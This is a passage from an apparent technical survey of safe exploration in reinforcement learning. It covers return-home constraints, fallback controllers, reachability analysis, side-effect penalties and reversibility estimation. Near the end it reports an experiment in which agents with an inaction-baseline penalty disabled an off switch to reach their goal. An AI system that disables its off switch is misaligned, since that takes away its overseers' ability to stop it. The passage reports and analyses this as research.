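The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. The most cautious constrained rover still learned more than twice as much, and the one with a safety level of δ = 0.70 learned eleven times as much. Among the constrained rovers, those with higher safety levels learned less. A level between 0 and 0.70 may have been even better, or the rover may have begun to get stuck just below 0.70.

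Moldovan and Abbeel also tried the safety condition without σ, requiring a return probability of 0.98 in the average world. This rover did as badly as the unconstrained one. As with the doubtful climb, under the rover's belief any given slope has at least a tiny chance of being gentle enough, and in the average world the rover can retry until it succeeds. Almost every crater therefore counts as escapable, and the condition has no effect. This is the best evidence in the paper that the correction is necessary, since this rover differed from the one with the full safety condition only in lacking σ.

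The planning times are acceptable for a rover. At δ = 0.98, planning takes six seconds, 3.6 times as long as without a safety condition, but the rover needs a quarter of an hour to cross a square. Six seconds would be far too long for a helicopter. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* criticises the method because solving a large linear program at every step is computationally demanding even when there are few states.

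The entropy figures are not proportional to the area explored. Under the normal distributions that Moldovan and Abbeel assumed, halving the uncertainty about a square's height reduces the entropy by the same amount whether the uncertainty falls from 20 centimetres to 10 or from 2 centimetres to 1. A rover can therefore reduce the entropy by measuring familiar ground more precisely. The run was also very long. The rover drove about 300 kilometres and took an average of three steps per square. A constraint that prevents the rover from getting stuck helps most on long runs. In a run of 50 steps, an unconstrained rover might well learn more, because it would lose fewer steps if it got stuck.

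The experiment used only one area of terrain, and the paper reports a single total for each safety level, without a spread. The three levels might rank differently elsewhere. The rover also began with a good map, and the simulated moves depended only on slope, so it could not sink into sand or break a wheel. The experiment shows that the algorithm can handle 5,000 states and avoid traps when its belief is well founded, but it provides little evidence about a rover with a poor map. Moldovan and Abbeel also did not report how often a rover recalled at a random moment would have reached its starting point, which δ is supposed to control.

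### How the guarantee can erode

At the beginning of each round, the algorithm as printed sets s₀ to the agent's current state, then uses s₀ as the state to return to when it computes the return policy. The agent therefore checks whether it could get back to where it is now, not to where it first started. Moldovan and Abbeel had judged moves in the same way in their workshop paper, but it did no harm there because they required return to be certain. With a safety level below 1, each round can add a small risk of not getting back, and these risks compound over the rounds.

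Moldovan and Abbeel do not discuss this. The calculations that follow are an analysis of the algorithm as printed, not a published finding.

Imagine a series of ledges, one below the other. The agent can always go down a ledge. Each climb back up is possible with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the agent can't tell whether a climb is possible until it tries. The safety level is 0.6.

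| Ledges descended | True chance of getting back to the top | Bound for the latest descent, home moves with the agent | Bound if home stays at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a moving home, every descent passes the test, because the agent checks only the climb back to the ledge it is about to leave. After five descents, it has one chance in three of getting back to the top. If home stayed at the top, the agent would stop after the first ledge. A small change to the algorithm, storing the original home separately, would correct this.

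A fixed home solves only part of the problem. Suppose the agent can see on arrival whether the climb back is possible, as it can in the grid worlds. If the climb is possible, the agent's chance of getting home rises to 1, and it may risk another descent under the same safety level. Each decision is acceptable given what the agent knows at the time, but because each new plan allows the full risk, the chance of going down five ledges and still having a way back is again 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

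*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) describes the same effect in automated driving. A car should take two curves as fast as possible, with a total crash probability of no more than 0.1. The first plan uses the whole allowance on the first curve and takes the second slowly. If the car gets through the first curve, the controller makes a new plan with a fresh allowance of 0.1 and takes the second curve fast too. The total probability of a crash is then 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19.

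In the worst case, the chance of a way back after n moves is δⁿ, which at δ = 0.98 is practically zero for 15,000 moves. This is only a lower limit, because most moves on open ground carry no risk. At this δ, a single doubtful climb can carry a true risk of about 1%. If 150 of the rover's 15,000 moves had each carried that risk, it would have had about a 22% chance of still being able to return to the start. This erosion of the guarantee could even help the rover explore, since a rover whose home moves with it can leave a region for good and continue from lower ground. This may partly explain why the rover at δ = 0.70 learned so much.

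One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the moves. For a 90% chance of having a way back after 15,000 moves, each move could add a risk of only 1 in 150,000. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) finds such limits very conservative for long missions, partly because they ignore how failures at neighbouring steps are correlated. The alternative is to limit the risk of the whole mission. According to *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022), this is harder to compute because it involves the probabilities of entire trajectories instead of single steps.

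The agent could also begin with a larger allowance and reduce it over time. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves for a different learning algorithm that if the permitted failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, total failures after T steps grow only in proportion to √T. Four times as many steps then cause twice as many failures, which may be tolerable for a robot in a workshop. For a rover that nobody can rescue, the risks over its whole life must add up to less than a fixed limit, so its allowance would have to shrink faster, for example by halving after each use.

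## Safety through a fallback controller or a known safe region

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent has to work out a way back before every move. In industry, people often already know one, because an ordinary controller runs the plant every day without damaging it. Several researchers, most of them engineers, built on this. They consider exploration safe if a trusted controller can take over at any moment, or if the agent stays inside a region that the designer knows to be safe.

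Hans and colleagues at Siemens developed the fallback idea for gas turbines in 2008. A turbine delivers more power as it burns more fuel, but at high output its combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage it. An agent looking for the best setting therefore has to run the turbine close to the output at which humming can cause damage.

### Fatal rewards and doomed states

Hans and colleagues do not ask the designer for a list of error states. The designer sets a threshold τ, and any transition with a reward below τ counts as fatal. Three kinds of state follow from this:

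- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition from then on.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical, but at least one action there may cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- Every other state is safe.

The agent must never enter a supercritical state. It may enter a critical one, provided that it then acts correctly.

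The threshold works only if the reward reflects the damage. In Geibel and Wysotzki's feed tank, the reward depended only on the outflow, so no reward threshold would have detected an overflow. The definition is also as strict as a safety level of 1 in Moldovan and Abbeel's method, so even a tiny, unavoidable chance of a fatal failure makes every state supercritical.

Hans and colleagues tested their method on BurnSim, a simulation they wrote themselves. Its state consists of the fuel supply f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. The humming and the reward then follow from the new fuel supply:

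hₜ₊₁ = max( 2fₜ₊₁hₜ , fₜ₊₁/5 )

rₜ = 4fₜ₊₁² − ( (hₜ₊₁ − fₜ₊₁/5) / 5 )²

The threshold τ is −1. Established humming grows at every step when f is above 0.5, because the factor 2f is then greater than 1, and it dies down when f is below 0.5.

The fallback controller, or backup policy, raises the fuel if f is at most 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. Suppose an agent starts with an idle turbine and raises the fuel at every step. The equations give the following values near the end of the climb:

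| Fuel | Humming | Reward at this step | Lowest reward if the backup policy now takes over | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | 0.56 | Safe |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | −0.23 | Critical |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | −10.8 | Supercritical |
| 0.95 | 3.35 | 3.21 | −138 | Supercritical |

The reward rises all the way, so the agent can't detect the danger from it. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues use the last of these states as their example in Siemens's patent on the method, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system* (2013). Its reward is almost three times the average under the best possible policy. But even if the agent cuts the fuel at once, the humming climbs to about 59, and the first fatal transition comes two steps later.

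### The safety function and the backup policy

To recognise such states in time, the agent estimates a safety function, which gives the lowest reward it would observe if it took action a in state s and then followed the backup policy. The fourth column of the table shows these values for the action that raised the fuel to each level. The agent takes an untried action only if the estimate is at least τ.

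Each time the agent tries a new action and the backup policy brings the turbine back, the agent records the lowest reward along the way. To estimate this reward for an untried action, it fits a quadratic surface to the closest records, ten by default.

In a version where fuel is the only variable, for example, the lowest rewards for fuel values of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 are 0.63, 0.56 and −0.23. A quadratic curve through these three points predicts about −1.75 for 0.90. This is far from the true value of −10.8, but both are below −1, so the agent correctly refuses the action.

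The agent also expands its territory gradually, by giving every state a level:

1. It follows the backup policy until the turbine settles down, and assigns level 0 to the states it passes through.
2. In each state of the current level, it checks the untried actions with the safety function and takes those that pass.
3. If an action leads to a new state, that state gets the next level. The backup policy then takes the system back to familiar states, and any new state on the way back keeps the level of the state before it.
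4. When no permitted action remains at the current level, the agent moves on to the next.

The agent needs a route to the states where it still has something to try. In a small deterministic system, it can search a graph of its past moves. Otherwise, it groups similar states and uses reinforcement learning to find the route, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target state.

If a plant has no safe controller, the agent can learn a backup policy from a teacher's demonstrations. Hans and colleagues change the usual equation for Q so that it tracks the lowest reward to come instead of the sum of rewards:

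Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition to s′. This is close to Heger's worst-case criterion, but the pessimism is an advantage in this case because the controller's only task is to bring the plant back to safety.

### Results on the simulated turbine

Hans and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they supplied the backup policy and used graph search to find the agent's routes. In the second, the agent learned its backup policy from 324 demonstrated transitions and found routes by reinforcement learning. Afterwards they computed control policies from the collected data by dynamic programming and by neural fitted Q iteration, a form of Q-learning that trains a neural network on stored data.

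| | Supplied backup policy | Learned backup policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration steps | about 52,000 | about 98,000 |
| Average reward, dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Average reward, neural fitted Q iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |

Neither exploration included a fatal transition, and 1.166 is the best possible average. The supplied backup policy alone ends up alternating between fuel levels of 0.40 and 0.45 and averages about 0.73, so the agent gained a good deal from exploring.

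The second agent explored a smaller area because its backup policy damped the humming more slowly. This made the lowest rewards on the way back worse, so the safety function rejected actions earlier. How far an agent can explore under this method depends on how well its backup policy can return it to safety.

Hans and colleagues conclude that with these two components "safe exploration is basically solved". The evidence is thin, because BurnSim has two variables and no randomness, so a single trip back shows exactly what will happen on every later trip. In a plant with random disturbances, the lowest reward on one trip is weak evidence of the lowest possible. In the patent, they claim only that the method avoids the danger "very largely". In the paper, they also list open questions, including how to estimate the error of the safety function and how to handle systems with many variables.

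Hans and colleagues criticize the methods of Heger, of Neuneier and Mihatsch, and of Geibel for relying on known models or tolerating errors, but do not say which fault belongs to which method. All three methods learn by trial and error without a model, so only the criticism about tolerating errors applies. The only earlier approach that Hans and colleagues accept as covering exploration in dangerous settings is apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2005. It relies on a teacher who acts safely and preferably near-optimally, whereas a backup policy only needs to be safe.

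### Small changes to a safe routine

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández also start from a controller that is safe but far from optimal, which they call the baseline behaviour. They improve on it by adding small random changes to its actions. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), handles continuous states and actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel.

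The agent's policy is a memory of cases, each containing a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the return. In a new state, the agent looks up the closest case. If that case is within a distance θ, the state counts as known and the agent uses the stored action. Otherwise the state counts as unknown, and the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a known state. Unlike Geibel and Wysotzki's agent, this one doesn't have to enter error states to learn which states are risky, because it treats every unknown state as risky.

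In the first of two learning stages, the agent builds its memory by copying the baseline. García and Fernández tried storing everything the baseline did over 100 helicopter flights, which produced 600,000 cases, but the resulting policy kept crashing the helicopter. Small copying errors added up until the helicopter reached states unlike any in the memory. PI-SRL avoids this by letting the agent fly from the start and using the baseline's action only in unknown states. It stores those actions as new cases, so the memory grows to cover the states the agent reaches.

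In the second stage, the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ to its stored actions. It learns only from episodes whose total reward is within 5% of the best so far. After such an episode, it replaces a stored action if the noisy version turned out better than expected, and adds the unknown states it visited as new cases. When the memory is full, it drops the cases it uses least.

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks. The table gives the noise level that worked best in each, beyond which failures increased without any gain in reward:

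| Task | What counts as a failure | Best σ | Failures at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | Hitting a wall or an obstacle | 0.09 | 78.8 on average in 500 trials |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | The pole tips or the cart leaves the track | 0.00009 | 243 in the published runs of 12,000 trials |
| Hovering a helicopter | A crash | 0.009 | A low number in 5,000 episodes |
| Managing a company against five competitors | Bankruptcy | 90 | A low number in 100 episodes |

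In the parking task, the total reward at the best noise level was 3,053, compared with about 2,375 for 500 trials of the baseline, but the car hit something in about one trial in six. At σ = 0.0009 the car never hit anything, but it parked only slightly better than the baseline.

The helicopter results are more encouraging. The baseline scored about −78,000 points per flight. At a moderate noise level, PI-SRL averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 flights with no crashes. At the best noise level, it averaged about −15,100 with a few crashes. The evolutionary method that won a 2009 competition on this task scored slightly better, at about −14,300, but crashed significantly more often.

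The tasks themselves partly explain this difference. A helicopter gets the most reward when it hovers near its target position, which is also far from the conditions under which it crashes. As the agent improved, its known states moved away from danger. In the parking task, the baseline took the long way round an obstacle. PI-SRL first learned to pass closer to the obstacle and then found a shorter path on its other side, so it had to get closer to a collision to improve.

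The user controls the danger through σ, which is not a probability. The best values in the four tasks range from 0.00009 to 90, partly because the actions have different units. García and Fernández recommend starting with a very low σ and raising it until the policy is good or the damage becomes too great. If the user has to raise σ until damage appears, the search causes failures, as the search for Geibel and Wysotzki's weight ξ did.

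Setting σ to 0 doesn't guarantee safety either. In one test, García and Fernández tripled the random noise in the car's steering after the agent had copied the baseline. The car then kept colliding, even though the agent added no noise of its own. Neither the baseline, which had been safe under the old conditions, nor the cases copied from it were reliable under the new ones.

PI-SRL calls the baseline only after the agent has left the known states, whereas the safety function in the turbine method checks an action before the agent takes it. García and Fernández concede in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that PI-SRL may call the baseline too late. In a 2013 follow-up with colleagues, they let the probability of following the baseline rise gradually as the agent approaches the limit θ.

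### Computing the border in advance

A designer who has a model of the system and knows how strong its disturbances can be can compute the border of the safe region before the agent explores. Gillula and Tomlin (2011) did this with reachability analysis in *Guaranteed Safe Online Learning of a Bounded System*. According to Moldovan and Abbeel, the method is meant for linear systems with bounded disturbances.

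Reachability analysis works backwards from failure. The designer starts with the set of failure states, then adds every state from which the worst possible disturbance can force the system into the set, whatever the controller does. Repeating this until the set stops growing gives all the states from which no controller can guarantee avoiding failure. The learner may take any action while the system is outside this set. When the system reaches the border, a safety controller overrides the learner with an action that keeps the system out.

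Suppose a cart is learning to drive near a cliff. Its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s², and gusts of wind can push it towards the edge at up to 0.5 m/s², so its net deceleration is 1.5 m/s² in the worst case. A cart moving towards the edge at speed v then needs v²/3 metres to stop, which is 3 metres at 3 m/s. The learner may steer and accelerate freely until the cart is v²/3 metres from the edge, and then the brakes take over.

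Reachability analysis computes the set of states that Hans and colleagues call supercritical, but with a worst-case disturbance in place of chance. Their agent has to estimate this set from samples, and the estimate depends on how good its backup policy is. Reachability analysis provides both the set's border and a controller that keeps the system from crossing it. It works with any learning method because the learner doesn't need any information about the border.

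All of this depends on the assumed disturbance. If the wind can push with an acceleration of 1, the cart needs 4.5 metres to stop, and an override at 3 metres comes too late. A cautious designer who allows for 1.5 has to keep the cart 9 metres from the edge at the same speed, so much of the area the learner was supposed to explore is off limits.

### Moldovan and Abbeel's objections

A system that can withstand every disturbance within the bound can visit the border of the safe region any number of times without risk. Moldovan and Abbeel's objection to safe regions, that safety can depend on how often an agent visits a state, therefore does not apply to such a system.

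The objection applies again when the disturbances have no firm limit. If they follow a normal distribution, as the inflows of the feed tank did, an arbitrarily large one is always possible. The designer then has to choose a cut-off, and the risk that a disturbance will exceed it grows with the number of steps. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per step, the probability of at least one larger disturbance within 10,000 steps is about 63%. It will do harm only if the system is near the border at the time, but a safe region by itself doesn't limit how often the system is there.

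Moldovan and Abbeel object that Hans and colleagues ignore the uncertainty in their estimated transition probabilities. This doesn't quite fit the turbine method, whose safety function predicts a lowest reward directly and contains no transition probabilities. But the objection still applies in substance, because the prediction is a single number without a margin of error. An agent would treat the same prediction the same way whether it had ten close records or ten distant ones.

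A designer could answer the objection by computing a margin of error for each prediction and permitting an action only if the lower end is above τ. The agent would then stop earlier where it has little data, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's correction makes their agent cautious about doubtful climbs. The level scheme already helps a little because it keeps new actions close to states the agent has explored.

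This criticism applies less to PI-SRL because the distance to the closest case measures the agent's ignorance, though only very roughly. The agent treats a state as known if it has been close by once, even if the outcome there was due to luck.

Moldovan and Abbeel raise the same objection to a method for unmanned aircraft that Geramifard and colleagues published in 2011. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this approach uses a function to check each action the learner proposes and replaces any that fails the check with a teacher's action. The survey adds that the designer must correctly specify the forbidden states and know at least part of the system's model.

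### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

In the same survey, García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into two branches. Methods in the first change what the agent optimises, for example by considering the worst case, subtracting a measure of risk or adding a constraint. Methods in the second leave the objective alone and change how the agent explores, either with knowledge from outside or with a measure of risk that guides its choice of actions. They place the positions as follows:

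| Method | What it changes | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Geibel and Wysotzki | The objective | Weighted sum of return and risk |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | The objective | Constraint |
| Hans and colleagues | The exploration | Learner asks a teacher for help |
| PI-SRL | The exploration | Learner asks a teacher for help |

The survey's overview of methods does not include Gillula and Tomlin. Their override would fit best in the overview's second branch, next to Geramifard and colleagues' method, because it replaces the learner's actions without changing the reward.

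García and Fernández's classification of Moldovan and Abbeel's method is debatable. They admit that constrained methods could belong to either branch, since the agent still maximises the same total, but decide that adding a constraint changes the problem enough to count as a new objective. They fault constrained methods in general for failing to prevent fatal consequences in the short term. This criticism is fair when the limit applies only to the finished policy, as Geibel and Wysotzki's does. Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint applies to exploration from the first move, so on this point their method has more in common with a backup policy than with the other methods in its branch.

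## Whether losing the way back is the same as doing harm

Before an agent can avoid danger, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. Geibel and Wysotzki count the error states that a designer has marked, Moldovan and Abbeel count any move that may leave the agent unable to get home, and Hans and colleagues count a reward below a threshold. All three definitions can cover a crashed helicopter, but they differ on more ordinary events. Moldovan and Abbeel's workshop paper mentions a good test case, a personal robot that has to explore a house to do the housework efficiently but must not damage objects or hurt people.

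### Four events in one house

Suppose the robot cleans rooms and charges at a dock in the hall. Its designer has marked one error state, the foot of the stairs, because a fall would wreck the robot. The robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans, loses 10 if it damages itself and gets 0 otherwise. A reward below −1 counts as fatal. The robot's state records only its position. Four things might happen:

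- The robot falls down the stairs and breaks.
- It drives into the cellar and the door falls shut behind it. The robot still works, but there is nothing in the cellar for it to do and no way out.
- It knocks over a vase, which breaks, and then drives back to its dock.
- It goes through a one-way door into an annexe. It can't get back into the main house, but the annexe has its own dock and plenty of rooms to clean.

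| Event | Error states | Return home | Reward threshold | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall down the stairs | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous | A wrecked robot |
| Locked cellar | Acceptable | Dangerous | Acceptable | No damage, but the robot is useless |
| Broken vase, then home | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | A broken vase |
| One-way door to the annexe | Acceptable | Dangerous | Acceptable | None |

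The error states and the reward threshold give the same answer in every row because both depend on what the designer thought of beforehand. Neither detects the broken vase, although the threshold would have if the designer had subtracted 10 points for it. The return criterion also misses the vase, but it is the only one that detects the cellar without anyone having thought of it. However, it also rules out the annexe, because it tests only whether the robot can get home, not what the robot would lose by staying away.

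### A trap that nobody marked

No error state is reachable from the cellar, so its risk is 0 under Geibel and Wysotzki's definition. In an example without the annexe, the robot works without end and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in each hour it spends upstairs. Every policy that keeps it upstairs has a risk of 1, because it will eventually fall. If the way to the cellar is safe, going straight there has a risk of 0, so a minimum-risk policy does that. With a risk limit of 0.1, the robot could work upstairs for 105 hours and would then have to shut itself in the cellar.

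Geibel and Wysotzki's method partly addresses this. The cellar becomes less attractive as the algorithm gives more weight to the return, because a robot locked in there earns nothing. Even at the start of the search, the algorithm breaks ties in risk by choosing the action with the higher return, so the robot would prefer a perfectly safe dock to the cellar. If the risk is discounted by a factor of 0.99 per hour, staying upstairs has a risk of only about 0.09, which is within the limit.

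These answers work for an agent that already knows what the cellar is like. An agent that learns by trial and error finds out by going in, and then it cannot use what it has learned. The designer could mark the cellar as an error state, but would have to foresee the problem.

### What counts as home

In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, a state is a square on a map, and the agent is home when it reaches the right square. A household robot with this kind of state could smash every vase in the house and still count as safe, as long as it could drive back to its dock.

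The obvious remedy is to include the vase in the state. Each position then becomes two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken, and the home state is the dock with the vase intact. A robot that breaks the vase can still reach the dock, but not the home state. Its chance of getting home is 0, so the criterion forbids breaking the vase.

The criterion forbids every permanent change that the state records, however trivial, just as it forbids breaking the vase. A scratch on the floor or a page torn off a calendar makes the home state unreachable. If the state records dust and the robot can't put it back where it was, the robot isn't allowed to clean even one room.

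A more detailed state also makes planning harder. In 2011, Moldovan and Abbeel expected their method to handle grid worlds of 10,000 states or more. A house with 5,000 positions has 10,000 states if it contains one vase that can be intact or broken, and more than 5 million if it contains ten.

A compromise is to define home more loosely, as any state in which the robot is at its dock and the vase is whole, regardless of scratches and dust. The designer then has to decide which changes matter, which takes the same kind of judgement as marking error states. But the return criterion still saves the designer some work, because the agent can work out for itself which states it can't return from.

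Error states also depend on how the state is described. A designer can mark "vase broken" as an error only if the state records whether the vase is broken.

### Lists in a plant and lists in a house

Designers can mark error states with a general rule instead of naming them one by one, which makes the task easier. Geibel and Wysotzki mention states in which some parameter is outside its permissible range or a robot is inside an obstacle. In the feed tank, a single rule about the level defines infinitely many error states. An engineer who knows how much pressure a vessel can bear can write a similar rule for a chemical plant.

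Nobody can list every safe state for a robot in a whole house, where it may meet a sleeping cat or a child's drawing on the floor. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore recommend having an expert write the safe set only when the state space is simple enough. In a more open environment, a criterion that needs no such list has an advantage, even if it detects only one kind of danger.

Moldovan and Abbeel note in their 2012 paper that a user can impose other conditions alongside the return criterion, each with its own probability. One such condition limits the chance that the agent leaves a predefined safe set. The owner of the house could require a 95% chance that the agent gets home and a 99.9% chance that the vases survive. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* likewise combines a safety condition with a return condition.

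The combination would detect the fall, the cellar and the broken vase, but it would still forbid the annexe, because an extra condition can only rule out more policies. To allow harmless or worthwhile one-way steps, the designer has to weaken the return condition or replace it with something that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

### Counting lost possibilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, chose the second option. They compare an agent that would break a vase because it stands on the shortest path with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are permanent, but only the first is unnecessary. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

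r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here d measures how far the new state deviates from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If breaking either object carries a 5-point penalty, the agent will walk around the vase, since the detour loses it only 1 point. It will still break the eggs for an omelette worth 50 points. The penalty is the same in both cases, so the difference in behavior comes from the reward. An agent with a valuable enough errand would also break the vase, which is the kind of trade Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to exclude when human lives are at stake.

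The simplest choice for d is unreachability, which is 1 minus the chance of getting back to the baseline. Breaking a single vase is enough to raise it to its maximum of 1. Krakovna and colleagues object that the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk has a similar limitation, because a run ends at its first error.

The proposed alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

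d(sₜ ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′ₜ ; s) − R(sₜ ; s), 0 )

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(x ; s) is the highest probability of reaching s from x under any policy. A discounted version gives less weight to states that take longer to reach.

A house with ten robot positions and two vases, each intact or broken, has 40 states. With both vases intact, the robot can reach all 40, since it can break either vase. Once it has broken one, it can reach only the 20 states in which that vase is broken, so the deviation from the intact house is 20/40 = 0.5. After it breaks the other, it can reach only 10 states, and the deviation is 30/40 = 0.75.

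The measure does increase with the second vase, but the deviation after k broken vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, so each vase adds half as much as the one before. The tenth adds less than 0.001. A hundred broken vases have a deviation of almost 1, only about twice that of a single one. This case, which Krakovna and colleagues do not discuss, weakens their claim to have solved the problem of the hundred vases. A permanent scratch on the floor would also have a deviation of 0.5 if the state included it, because it too halves the number of reachable states.

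Krakovna and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. People value some states much more than others, so each state in the sum could have a weight, which the agent might learn from human feedback. With these weights, a vase can count for more than a scratch. But the information about what matters then comes from people, as it does with error states.

### The choice of baseline

The results also depend on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds. In the first world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent designed to preserve the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because nobody can bring the sushi back once the person has eaten it. Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion has a related problem in a house with people in it. If the state records their breakfast, eating it makes the home state unreachable even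 if the robot does nothing.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The agent then has no reason to touch the sushi, but it may undo its own good work. In the second world, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing a vase from a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

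The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so it penalizes the agent for a change once, when the agent makes it. To account for delayed effects, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent then did nothing further.

In the third world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one leaves it where the agent can move it again. Even on the longer path, the agent cannot restore the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box.

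The agents learned by Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, and the scores are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one:

| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unreachability, starting state | No interference | High | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting state | 0 | High | Near 1 |
| Discounted relative reachability, inaction since the start | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
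| Relative reachability, stepwise | Near 1 | High | Near 1 |

The unreachability measure failed the box test with every baseline. Both paths make the exact starting state unreachable, so they receive the same penalty. This is the paper's clearest evidence that losing the way back is a poor measure of damage. Relative reachability distinguishes the two paths because pushing the box into a corner makes many more states unreachable.

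One weakness of the experiment is how Krakovna and colleagues chose β. For each penalty and each world, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score. The score measures what the designer wants, and the agent never sees it. The results show that a good value exists, but a designer who could score every side effect would hardly need a general penalty. The method also requires a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and doing nothing can be a bad baseline. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling it.

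Keeping options open can itself be harmful. In another test, an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing reachable states disabled the switch. Agents also penalized for gaining reachable states did not disable it, but the added penalty may also discourage useful changes.

### Learning which steps are irreversible

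To use reversibility, an agent has to know which steps it can undo. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate this from the order of events. A robot that moves back and forth between two rooms visits each before the other about equally often, whereas an intact vase always comes before a broken one. The researchers train a neural network to tell which of two observations came first, and treat a step as irreversible if the network is very confident about the order.

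This gives an estimate of how reversible an action is, which should be near 0.5 for a step the agent regularly undoes and near 0 for one it never undoes. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the true value is at least half the probability that the agent returns to where it was. A low value therefore means that the agent rarely returns, but it may still be able to. For example, an agent may visit the kitchen before the bathroom on every run out of habit, even though it could go back.

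A second result sets a minimum for the estimate when the agent could undo the step. If the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state, and some sequence of K actions is certain to undo the step, the estimate is at least ρᴷ/2. For an agent that picks one of four moves at random on one step in ten, ρ is 0.025. In the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban, one push in the paper takes at least 17 moves to undo. The bound for 17 moves is about 3 · 10⁻²⁸, so in practice an estimate near 0 does not rule out a way back that long, and the support for the method comes from its experiments.

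Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimates in two ways. One agent pays a penalty for steps that seem irreversible, so it can still take them for a large enough reward. The other rejects such actions and draws again until it finds one that seems reversible enough. The main results were as follows:

- In a grid world called Turf, grass turns brown when the agent steps on it, and a stone path leads to the goal. An ordinary learner walked over the grass, while one with the penalty learned to keep to the path. An agent that rejected irreversible actions didn't spoil any grass during training, though it learned more slowly. It had learned its estimates beforehand from random behaviour.
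- On 1,000 Sokoban levels, a learner with the penalty consistently solved all of them and did visibly better than the same learner without it.
- In a pole-balancing task of up to 50,000 steps, an agent that chose at random but rejected irreversible actions kept the pole up seemingly without limit. Two standard learners reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The estimates came from random runs that lasted 20 steps on average.

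These are good results for avoiding irreversible steps, but they are weak evidence about whether such steps are harmful. In Turf, brown grass is both the only damage and the only permanent change. In the pole-balancing task, a fallen pole ends the run. None of these tasks has a permanent step that is simply harmless. Sokoban comes closest, because solving a level sometimes requires pushing a box permanently against a wall. A penalty on irreversible steps still allows that push, but a strict ban could make the level impossible. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that irreversibility can be good when it permanently removes a risk, as when someone seals off a dangerous staircase.

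*Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the method for basing its estimates only on comparisons between observations close together in time, which can miss long ways back, and for using the same threshold everywhere. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that instead trains its reversibility classifier on labels it asks for.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, object that the order of events cannot distinguish harmless rest from being trapped. A robot at its dock and a robot in the locked cellar both stay where they are, so a recording of either looks the same forwards and backwards. The objection applies when an agent judges the state it is already in, but it applies less to the step into the cellar, which never happens in reverse.

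Shaik and Venkataraman test recoverability directly in a simulator by saving the state, searching for a way back and then restoring the state. They also compare each trap with a reversible version of it. In one task, a robot arm pushes objects around a table. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. When they added a shelf below the edge, within reach of the arm, objects left the table just as often but none were lost for good.

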